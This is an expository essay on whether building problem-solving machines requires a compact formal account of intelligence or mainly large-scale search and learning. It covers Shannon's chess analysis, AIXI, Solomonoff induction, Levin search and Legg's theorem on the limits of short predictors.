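# Formal specification and large-scale computation as ways to build machines that solve problems

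## What are the two routes, and why do people disagree about them?

Artificial intelligence is the attempt to build machines that solve problems people have to think about, such as proving a theorem, playing chess or translating a text. Researchers have long disagreed about what they must understand before they can build such a machine. Some hold that they need an explicit, compact account of what intelligence is, much as a rocket engineer needs the laws of motion. Others hold that a fast enough computer can solve many problems without such an account by trying out many possibilities and learning from the results. The question was already open in 1961, when the mathematician Marvin Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the field had no generally accepted theory of intelligence, and described programs that searched and learned without one.

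Part of the disagreement comes from the word "specify", which covers three different things. A *problem specification* is an exact statement of a task that includes a test for accepting or rejecting any proposed solution. In chess, it consists of the rules and the definition of checkmate. People can also specify a method by giving the machine *built-in knowledge*, which means facts, features or rules about a domain, such as the maxim that a queen is worth about nine pawns. Finally, they might specify intelligence itself through a *compact formal account of intelligence*, a short mathematical definition or algorithm that would produce capable behaviour across many kinds of problem. It would lead to good chess play without mentioning chess. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and contain no advice on how to play well, so someone can have a complete problem specification without either of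 the other two.

### Chess from Poe to Shannon

In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a courtier of the Austrian empress, built a figure of a Turk, seated at a box full of machinery, that appeared to play chess. Its later owner, Johann Maelzel, exhibited it in Europe and the United States. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the April 1836 issue of the Southern Literary Messenger, the magazine he edited, that a man must be working it. He was right, and Pollin (1997), in *April 1836 (Notes)*, identifies the man as an Alsatian chess teacher called Schlumberger, whom two boys had seen climbing out of the machine in Baltimore nine years before Poe's article. Pollin also shows that Poe took most of his case from other writers.

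Besides citing what he saw on stage, Poe claimed that one could prove in advance, as in mathematics, that a mind directed the Turk's moves. His essay, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), compares the Turk with the calculating machine of the English inventor Charles Babbage. In a calculation, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next, so a train of wheels can run through the whole sequence. Chess has no such sequence, Poe argued: "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other." Even if the builder arranged a sequence, the opponent's free choices would interrupt it. Poe also took the Turk's occasional defeats as evidence against its being a true machine, which he thought would always win. Making a machine win every game, he reasoned, is no harder in principle than making it win one.

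His mistake was to picture a chess machine as running through one fixed series of moves. A machine can instead follow a rule that gives a reply to every position, with the opponent's move as an input. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined a strategy this way in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), as a process for choosing a move in any position. His paper contains a procedure for perfect play. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. The lists end because the rules make a game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then marks each final position as a win, a loss or a draw and works backward, keeping at each position the result that is best for the player whose turn it is. When it gets back to the present position, it has found the best move.

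No computer will ever finish this procedure. Shannon reckoned about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so that one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side. That makes (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games. For a machine that examines one per microsecond the arithmetic is:

10¹²⁰ games × 10⁻⁶ seconds per game ÷ (3 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years

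Shannon printed "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is correct as a lower bound but much too low as an estimate. Faster hardware makes no practical difference. In the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2025) repeats the estimate for modern processors with up to 100,000 cores and finds a speed-up of about 10⁸, which would still leave about 10⁹⁸ years. A table storing the right move for every position instead would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

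Shannon's procedure is an *unbounded solution*, a fully stated program that would solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. A *bounded solution* is a program that solves the problem on computers people can build. This distinction shows what was wrong with Poe's argument from the Turk's defeats, which Shannon called a non sequitur. Tolerable and perfect play can rest on the same principle, since a search can stop early or run to the end. But perfect play takes vastly more computation, and Poe had no notion of that difference.

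For a bounded solution Shannon looked to human knowledge of the game. There was a precedent in a machine that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. It needed no search, because an explicit set of rules covers that ending. Nobody had such rules for the whole game, so Shannon proposed to search a few moves ahead and then estimate how good each resulting position was with a formula of this kind:

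score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − ½(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + ΔM/10 + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M counts available moves. The weights are built-in knowledge, and Shannon described the last two as his own rough estimates. The machine assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and the replies that are worst for White lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

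The computing time depends on how far ahead the machine looks. At Shannon's rate of one line of play per microsecond, looking two moves ahead for each side takes about a second, three moves about 17 minutes and four moves nearly 12 days. Each further move multiplies the work by a thousand, so a computer a million times faster can look only two moves further ahead. Programmers therefore needed ways to skip lines that could not affect the choice of move, as well as better machines. IBM's Deep Blue, a program built around very deep search, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

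### What a test for solutions provides

Chess has an exact test of success, and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, asked what a machine could do with such a test alone. In his 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, he called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. A *checker* is a procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

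Any such test is a computation, so a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can carry it out. McCarthy could therefore restate every well-defined problem as finding an input n for which f(n) = r, given a computable function f and a target r. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Here f multiplies a pair of numbers, r is 8,051, and a machine that tries pairs in order will find 83 and 97. For some functions, the computation never ends on certain inputs, so a machine that waited for each one to finish could get stuck. Instead, the machine runs the first candidate for one step, then the first two candidates for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on. It eventually finds a solution if there is one. Otherwise it runs forever, and no machine can determine in every case whether a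 solution exists.

McCarthy had a low opinion of this blind enumeration as a practical method. He compared it to looking for the proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays in some order. He also could not find a best replacement, because no machine is fastest on every problem. A machine that always guesses the same constant beats all others when that constant is the answer. He thought the main flaw of enumeration was that it had no measure of partial success, because it helps a great deal to know when a search is close to a solution. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that the approach had not seemed promising even at the time, and that he had put most of his effort into methods that used knowledge of facts.

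Minsky drew the same contrast five years after McCarthy's paper. In one sense, he wrote, all well-defined problems are trivial, because a blind search through all possibilities will eventually find any solution that exists. But for any serious problem, that search takes far too long. He pointed out that even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not search through all the possibilities in chess, so better hardware alone would not be enough.

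Minsky looked for the remedy in better search and in learning. *Search* means using computation to generate and compare candidate solutions or actions, and exhaustive search is its crudest form. *Learning* means using computation to adjust a system's parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, so that it does better on data or experience. Minsky described a simple learning method called hill-climbing, which changes each parameter slightly, measures the effect on the score, and then takes a step in the direction of steepest improvement. The work of finding that direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. People train today's neural networks with a related method that uses calculus to find the direction. Minsky saw a serious obstacle in what he called the mesa phenomenon. On hard problems, most small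 changes don't affect the score, so the climber wanders on flat ground. He doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce an efficient general problem solver and expected a hierarchy of many, a view that differs from both of the positions people defend now.

### The two positions

The case for the formal route starts from the difference between Poe and Shannon. Even with an infinitely fast computer, Poe would have had no chess program to run, because he did not understand what work the machine had to do. Shannon did understand, and could write the program down even though no computer would finish running it. Supporters of this route argue that builders of general intelligence are in Poe's position until they can write a program that would be intelligent on an unlimited computer. The best-known attempt is AIXI, an equation for an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed.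 Supporters accept that a solution that works with limited computing power may come decades later, as it did in chess, but they argue that nobody can solve a problem with limited computing power if nobody could solve it with infinite power. They also value an explicit account because it lets people reason about what a machine will do, and where its aims differ from theirs, before anybody builds it.

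*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the computational route. Rich Sutton, a machine learning researcher, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and search and learning, which can use the additional computation, overtake other methods. Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself.

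The two positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Sutton's historical cases compare computation with built-in knowledge of a domain, and a formula such as AIXI contains no such knowledge, so a supporter of the formal route could accept every case. His claim about the contents of minds challenges that route more directly, but it leaves open whether the *process* of discovery has a short description, and he clearly thinks that people can write such processes down. The main disagreement is over whether builders must understand how a solution works before a machine can find it. Poe's example suggests that they must at least know what to compute. Minsky answered that even when people do not know how to solve a problem, they can program a machine to search for the solution, and the search program is itself fully explicit. On that view, a builder needs to understand only a checker and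 a search procedure, at least where a checker exists. McCarthy warned that some worthwhile problems have no checker, because their answers are only more or less satisfactory and nobody can tell in reasonable time whether a better one is available.

### How much computation is enough?

Anyone who takes the computational route has to ask how much computation a problem needs, because a method that requires searching 10¹²⁰ games of chess is useless in practice. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, included a "theory of the size of a calculation" among its topics because trying all possible answers in order solves any well-defined problem, but inefficiently.

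Researchers now measure the size of a calculation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *FLOP/s* is the number of these steps per second. A processor that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Training compute* is the computation used to make a model, which here means a system whose parameters are learned, and *inference compute* is the computation used each time the model runs. Shannon's chess program would need no training compute, because it computes only when choosing a move. A program that learns chess may need weeks of computation before its first game and then very little for each move.

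How much computation is enough depends on the task, the method and the required standard of play. Exhaustive search will never be able to play perfect chess, but a machine could beat every human player using 1997 hardware and methods improved over half a century. An estimate for a single task can start from a known test and a known number of possibilities. Nobody has either for human problem solving in general, so those estimates must start from something else, such as the computation a human brain performs or the rate at which existing systems improve as they grow.

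## What would a complete formal account of intelligence let us build?

Shannon's procedure would play perfect chess on an unlimited computer. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that the same computer would not drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has defined those tasks well enough to write even a hopelessly slow program for them. He proposed AIXI as the missing definition. It combines a rule for choosing actions with a prediction rule that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

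### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence, such as the next bit in a string of zeros and ones, by treating every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. Each program starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. This is also the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. The method discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far. It then gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the weight of the surviving programs that print it. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string x, then:

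probability that a follows x = M(xa) ÷ M(x)

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints "01" forever, so its next symbol is 0. The other is 17 bits long and prints "010101" and then ones forever. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁷, a ratio of 128 to 1, so the method predicts 0 with a probability of 128/129, or about 99.2%. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

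The method learns quickly. If the shortest program that produces the data is N bits long (the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*), the method makes at most N mistakes, provided it always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total is at most 1 at the start, so after k mistakes no more than 2⁻ᵏ is left. The correct program always keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴺ, so k cannot exceed N. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that generates an endless film. After fewer than N errors, Solomonoff induction would predict the rest of the film perfectly.

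Many sources are partly random. For these, Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have an expected sum of at most K ln 2 over an endless sequence, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the source. For a source with K = 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 693, so the differences must eventually shrink towards zero. A one-line formula can predict this well only because it doesn't have to run on a computer. Shane Legg later proved that any predictor a computer can run must itself be complex if it is to learn all sequences up to a high complexity.

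### AIXI

Hutter added actions and rewards. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule for the next action as a single equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

next action = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) {rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ} × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

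The parentheses after each max and Σ contain the quantity it ranges over, and m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^(−length of q): each q is a program that could be the agent's environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The sum covers all programs that reproduce the agent's whole past and then continue with one particular future. This is Solomonoff's weighting with actions as an extra input.
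- {rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ}: the total reward in that future.
- Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ): a sum over everything the agent might perceive at the last step, in which likelier perceptions count for more.
- max(aₜ₊ₘ): the choice of the best last action, given everything that has happened up to then.
- The dots and arg max: the same alternation of choosing and averaging, repeated back to the present. "Arg max" means that the result is the best action itself and not its value.

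Like AIXI, Shannon's chess machine works backward through a tree, but it assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the machine, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over possible environments.

The alternation leads an agent to gather information without a separate instruction to do so. One test problem in Veness and colleagues' paper, called Tiger, has a tiger behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points and opening the right one gains 10. Listening takes away 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. For an agent that already knows these rules, opening a door at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 points on average. After listening once, opening the safer door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the safer door is right with about 97% probability, and opening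 it is worth about +6.7. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore listen at least twice.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, assuming only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. That assumption is weaker than almost any that engineers make, but it excludes AIXI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is incomputable, so it is not among the programs that could make up its environment. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world or reason correctly about another AIXI agent. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment also have separate working memories, and neither can access the other's, so the model does not cover a robot that might drop something heavy on its own computer.

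Theorists have tried to fix this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces planning with predictions of its own future actions. Earlier results suggested that Self-AIXI would come to behave like AIXI, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that it does not always do so. Theorists are still revising the formal account of agents that are part of the world they act in, as any real machine would be.

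### What it would take to run AIXI

An ordinary computer could not finish AIXI's calculation in any amount of time, so, unlike Shannon's procedure, AIXI is not strictly an unbounded solution. The calculation covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a silent program will ever print another symbol.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, examined how far AIXI is from being computable. They call a quantity *limit computable* if some program can print a series of guesses that settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They argue that an ideal agent must meet at least this standard to guide practical research. Solomonoff's predictions meet it, but AIXI does not. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a machine that compares ever better estimates may never detect the tie. The other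 is that when the agent plans for an unlimited future, the usual definition of value assumes it survives forever. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit computable agent by changing that definition and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

Hutter's own answer was AIXItl, which limits each candidate program to t steps of computation per action and l bits of length. Each program proposes an action and estimates its value, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate that it can prove is not too high. Hutter showed that this agent is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits, in a sense he defines formally. Its computing time per action is of the order t × 2ˡ. A limit of 1,000 bits allows a program as long as 125 characters of text, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, far more than the 10¹²⁰ games in Shannon's estimate for chess.

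### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

Methods that search for a program to solve one well-defined problem can also require exponential amounts of computation. McCarthy's enumeration tried possible answers in a fixed order. In 1973, Leonid Levin proposed searching through programs that might compute the answer, giving shorter ones more time. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of l bits a share of 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and passes each output to a checker until one passes. If a program of l bits would find a correct answer, and running it and checking its output takes T steps, the search takes at most 2ˡ × T steps.

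For a solution program of 30 bits, the slowdown is up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. If running and checking the program takes a millisecond, the search may take 12 days. For a program of 60 bits, it may take 37 million years. At eight bits per character, 30 bits is less than four characters of text, so almost any program worth writing is much longer. Computer scientists correctly describe Levin search as optimal up to a constant factor, because the slowdown depends only on the program and not on the size of the problem, but that constant contains nearly all the difficulty of finding the program.

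Levin search also needs a fast checker. Hutter wanted a method for problems without one, such as multiplying two large matrices, where he knew of no quicker way to verify the result than to compute it. His algorithm uses proofs in place of a checker. The user supplies an exact specification of the function to compute, for example a slow program that is known to be correct. Three processes then run side by side:

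- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal logic. It collects every program that provably computes the required function within a provable time limit.
- Another, also with 10%, works out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- The last, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest time limit found so far. It stops and restarts with twice as many steps each time, so that it can switch when a faster program turns up.

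For any program p that the first process can find, the total time is at most 5t + d × s + c, where t is the proven time limit of p on the given input, s is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c do not depend on the input. When s is small compared with t, as it often is, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower on large enough inputs than the best program with a provable time limit, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

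The catch is that d and c can be enormous. The constant d is 40 × 2ᵏ, where k is the combined length of p and the formula for its time limit. The constant c is roughly 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. Even for a very short proof of 1,000 bits, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous" and adds that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a simpler algorithm whose running time is proportional to L² × t, with no exponential term. But any such method must still find the right proof among some 2ᴸ candidates, so the exponential factor is probably in a constant that the notation leaves out.

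### What approximations have achieved

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation to AIXI by simplifying both prediction and planning. Instead of considering all programs, their agent uses models that predict each bit from a limited number of preceding bits, at most 96 in their experiments. It still gives simpler models more weight. To plan, it samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones.

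"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" reports tests of a learning agent on nine small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe and a poker game with three cards. The agent started without knowing the rules. On the eight problems where it was compared with two earlier learning algorithms, it did as well or better, and with enough experience it came close to the best possible score. Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random took half a million steps of experience and about four seconds of computing per move, and the poker game took five million steps.

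The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the player can see only nearby walls and whatever is in a direct line. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when that was safe. Veness and colleagues did not expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because its models were too simple. The results were a success for the theory, since one design worked on nine problems without built-in knowledge of any of them, but they also show how much generality the designers had to give up to make the agent run at all.

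Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to do Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. They scored the networks by *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.014 bits. A network with the lowest possible average log-loss would combine the predictions of all the programs, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit to the data so far. With unlimited programs, running time and network capacity, this is Solomonoff induction.

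Larger networks predicted better. There was no exact Solomonoff predictor to compare them with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler kind of data for which an optimal method is known, and the largest ones matched it. Networks trained on random programs were slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as reversing strings and doing arithmetic. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, failed on sequences four times longer than those in training. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extends the idea to real-world data. Networks trained first on randomly generated data learned faster and generalised better when they were then trained on real data.

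A network that approximates the ideal predictor very well on average can still fail badly in rare, complex environments. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied a predictor whose expected total log-loss is within η bits of the minimum. Averaged over all environments, with simple ones counting for more, its additional prediction error is at most proportional to η. But in a single environment of complexity K, the additional error can be of the order of η × 2ᴷ. For η of one millionth of a bit and K = 30, that is about 1,000, whereas the ideal predictor's total error would be of the order of 30. Li and Teng prove that this worst case can occur in infinitely many environments.

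### Do builders need an unbounded solution first?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the term *unbounded analysis* for work on programs that would need impossibly large computers. The *AIXI* entry on Arbital, a website about alignment theory, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics problem. No real ball is a perfect sphere, but a student who cannot picture the simple case will not understand the complicated ones. Advocates of this method draw a similar lesson from Poe's mistake, that people who cannot state an unbounded solution are confused about what the problem is.

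Trying to write a program exposes confusion in the idea behind it. Someone who proposes that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", G, will get stuck writing the function that computes G, and faster hardware will not help. Shannon's procedure, by contrast, can be written as a program. A complete specification also lets critics identify exactly what they object to. Anyone who worries that AIXI would pursue the wrong aims can point to the term {rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ}, which adds up reward signals and includes nothing about what people meant them to represent.

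The method can also mislead if a theorist assumes away the hard part. For example, a theorist studying how an agent should design a successor might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The agent must then be larger than anything it designs, so the model cannot show how an agent could safely build one as capable as itself.

Machines now do many things for which nobody wrote an unbounded solution. This challenges the claim that such a solution must come first. A single language model can translate, write computer code and solve mathematical problems, though its builders never defined what makes a translation good. Li and Teng, who work within Solomonoff's theory, acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand how training a model to predict the next word produces such broad abilities.

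Defenders of the formal route can answer that the builders did write down a specification, the log-loss. It is exact, and theorists know what a perfect minimiser would do. *From AGI to ASI* describes training on internet text as an approximation to universal compression under limited resources, and AIXI as a recipe for the next step, adding planning to the predictor. On this view, Solomonoff wrote the unbounded solution in 1964 and engineers found a bounded version decades later, much as happened in chess. Others reject the comparison. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports that better compression did not improve access to the mechanism that generated the data, and concludes that success at prediction does not by itself show that a model approximates Solomonoff induction.

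The answer saves the argument but weakens it considerably. A training procedure is fully explicit, as Minsky's search programs were. But the people who wrote it did not have to understand translation, so the claim that they must first know how a solution works is false for at least some hard tasks. The log-loss also specifies less than the answer implies. It defines the best predictor for a given body of data, and the data determine which abilities that predictor will have. Grau-Moya and colleagues note of their own experiment that books, code and conversations come from people and so match the tasks people care about, while random programs rarely produce anything similar. The same short formula was used with both kinds of data, and most of what makes a language model useful came from the human text.

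## Can a powerful problem solver have a short description?

The formula for the log-loss fits on one line, but the language models trained with it consist of billions of numbers. Nobody knows whether those numbers have a much shorter description that would explain what a model can do. The neuroscientist David Marr raised a similar question about the brain in 1977 and thought the answer might differ from one problem to another.

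### Marr's two types of problem

Marr separated the theory of what a system must compute, and why, from the algorithms that compute it. For sorting a list, the theory fits in one sentence: the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. Programmers know dozens of sorting algorithms and can judge each one against that sentence. In Marr's terms, a problem has a Type 1 theory if people can state what to compute before they look for an algorithm.

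Marr doubted that every problem the brain solves is like this. *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems* reproduces a passage in which he described problems solved by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". He called this situation a Type 2 theory and suggested predicting how a protein folds as a candidate. Many forces act on the chain of amino acids, and a simplified theory has to ignore some of them, so its prediction fails if those forces are decisive at some stage. The neural network AlphaFold, trained on known structures, now accurately predicts the final shapes of many proteins, but it has not given biologists a short theory of folding.

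Even when a short theory exists, it may have little practical use. Marr noted that exhaustive search is in principle a computational theory of chess. Playing well within a time limit is a different problem, and it might be Type 2.

Minsky thought that intelligence as a whole had no central principle. In 1961 he expected a hierarchy of many mechanisms, and he later argued that human intelligence comes from the variety of such mechanisms. If he was right, a compact formal account of intelligence would leave out most of what makes people intelligent.

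### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff induction is a short formula that learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a program that a computer can run could be both short and nearly as general. In his model, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always returns a guess for the next one. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one.

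By this standard, some very short predictors can learn very complex sequences. The rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But every predictor fails completely on some sequence, and Legg showed how to construct such a sequence.

Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. To defeat it, an opponent runs the predictor at each step and writes down the opposite bit:

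| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern, yet the predictor is wrong every time. A rule that guesses the opposite of the last bit would learn this sequence easily. But if that rule starts by guessing 0, it is wrong at every step of 111111…. Someone could combine the two rules by using whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, or the majority rule when they are tied. But the combined predictor is wrong at every step of a sequence that begins 10011100.

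The same trick works against any predictor. The sequence that defeats it has a short description, which consists of the predictor's own program plus a few instructions for running it and flipping its output. If those instructions take c bits, a predictor of complexity K fails on a sequence of complexity at most K + c. A predictor that randomizes its guesses does no better than tossing a coin, because the opponent can estimate its probabilities and write down the less likely bit.

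Legg's theorem follows. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it cannot learn must have a complexity greater than n. But that complexity is at most K + c, so K must be greater than n − c. For example, if c is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be longer than 999,900 bits.

Legg also proved that predictors of about this length exist. His example runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts with one that fits the data. Some of these programs eventually stop printing, and the predictor cannot determine which, so Legg built in the number of programs that print forever. Once that many programs have printed enough symbols, the predictor stops waiting for the rest. For n = 1,000, this number takes up about 1,021 bits, nearly the whole length of the predictor. No algorithm can calculate it for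 every n, and the predictor cannot learn it from the sequence.

The theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove. Suppose they want to find a powerful predictor by proving that some program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. They could write a program that searches through all possible proofs, stops at the first proof of such a statement, and prints the predictor. Apart from n, the search program has a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and writing down n = 1,000,000 takes about 30 more. If the search succeeded, 1,030 bits would be enough to produce a predictor whose complexity must be about a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists in any formal system that proves only true statements of this kind. Legg estimated that reasonable formal systems contain no such proofs once n exceeds roughly 1,000.

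He concluded that there is no elegant and highly general theory of prediction that a computer could follow, and that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same limits apply to agents, because an agent that chooses actions to gain future rewards has to predict those rewards. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise saw no hope for a general algorithm that runs on a computer and can learn any computable data. A short program for AIXI-like intelligence has to give up part of AIXI's generality.

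### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences constructed to make them fail. A rock-paper-scissors player with a copy of the opponent's program could produce such a sequence. But most of what people want to predict, such as tomorrow's weather, does not depend on the predictor's program.

Legg also shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence, however complex, if some program generates it in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol, at least after some point. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data. Any sequence that people could compute in practice meets the condition on steps. The sequences that require long predictors take so long to compute that nobody will ever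 see more than a small part of one.

A short predictor therefore exists for practical sequences, but it is far too slow to use. After only 100 symbols it might need 2²⁰² steps, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰. If the predictor must also be fast, a version of the theorem still applies. The opponent needs barely more time than the predictor, because flipping a bit takes almost no time, so every fast predictor fails on some sequence that can be generated almost as quickly as the predictor runs. Legg suggested that a more useful theory might restrict both the predictor and the sequences and consider how quickly the predictor learns, though he expected the mathematics to be much harder.

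A short learning procedure can work very well when the possibilities are limited. Legg and colleagues explain that Solomonoff's bound on total error also holds for a learner that weighs a much shorter list of hypotheses, provided the true one is on the list.

A short program can also become a long predictor by absorbing data. A training program might take up 100 kilobytes, while the model it produces, with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, two million times as much. The model is already this long when it starts on a new task. Like every predictor, it still fails on some sequences, but this matters only if someone needs to predict them.

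A short training program does not make the trained model easy to understand. Hardly anyone now expects to write facts such as the usual colour of tires into an AI system by hand. Some researchers hoped instead that a good learning algorithm would store what it learned in a readable form. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simple learning algorithm, but nobody could read its knowledge from its 175 billion parameters. Legg's theorem does not imply, as some people infer, that models must become harder to interpret as they improve. The theorem concerns the length of a description, and a long description can be as orderly as an encyclopedia.

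### Is there a simple core still to be found?

Sutton holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex but the methods for discovering them are simple. This view is consistent with Legg's theorem and the example of language models. It does not settle how simple the methods are or whether people have already found the important ones.

Some AI safety researchers expect intelligence to have a fairly simple core that language models lack. They see today's huge spending on computation and engineering as a way to work around that lack. Their main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. They think the cortex starts out more or less random and runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. Human brains have had little time to evolve since our ancestors separated from those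 of chimpanzees, yet people with the same basic brain design later developed science, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can store 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. That is too little to list each connection, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain that learns, along with instructions for the rest of the body.

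This proves that the starting design is much shorter than a full description of the finished brain, but not that it is simple. The genome's 750 megabytes have room for thousands of specialised mechanisms, and a language model's training program is far shorter. The genome also needs a living cell to carry out its instructions, and a child needs years of contact with other people. Critics point out that there is no known case of a brilliant feral child. Supporters reply that deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar without having one to copy, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammatical sentences. This contrast is less clear because groups of small neural networks that had to cooperate have also developed codes with consistent meanings.

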